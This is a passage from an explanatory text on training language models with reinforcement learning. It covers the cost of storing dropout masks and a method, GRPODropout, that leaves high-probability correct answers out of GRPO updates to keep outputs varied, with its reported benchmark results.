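Plain dropout would add a much larger difference than rounding does. Storing the masks would remove the difference due to dropout, but for a model that applies dropout once in each of 28 layers of 1,536 units, the masks take about 5 kilobytes per token, or 16 gigabytes for 1,024 answers of 3,000 tokens. Saving the random seed for each mask would take far less space, but it works only if both programs turn the same seed into the same mask.

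In *GRPODropout* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026), dropout means removing whole answers from the update while leaving the network intact. The method chooses these answers deliberately instead of at random. It targets correct answers to which the model already assigns a high probability, because reinforcing them makes its output less varied. If a model solves a problem once by its usual route and once by an unusual one, the method may discard the usual solution and train the model on the other. It then adjusts the remaining advantages to compensate.

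Across three models and ten benchmarks, this method scored an average of 1.55 points higher than GRPO while using 12% fewer answers in the updates where there was something to learn. The models' outputs stayed much more varied. The gain is consistent with the benefit of the entropy bonus in training on a single problem, but it doesn't show whether switching off units in the network would help.
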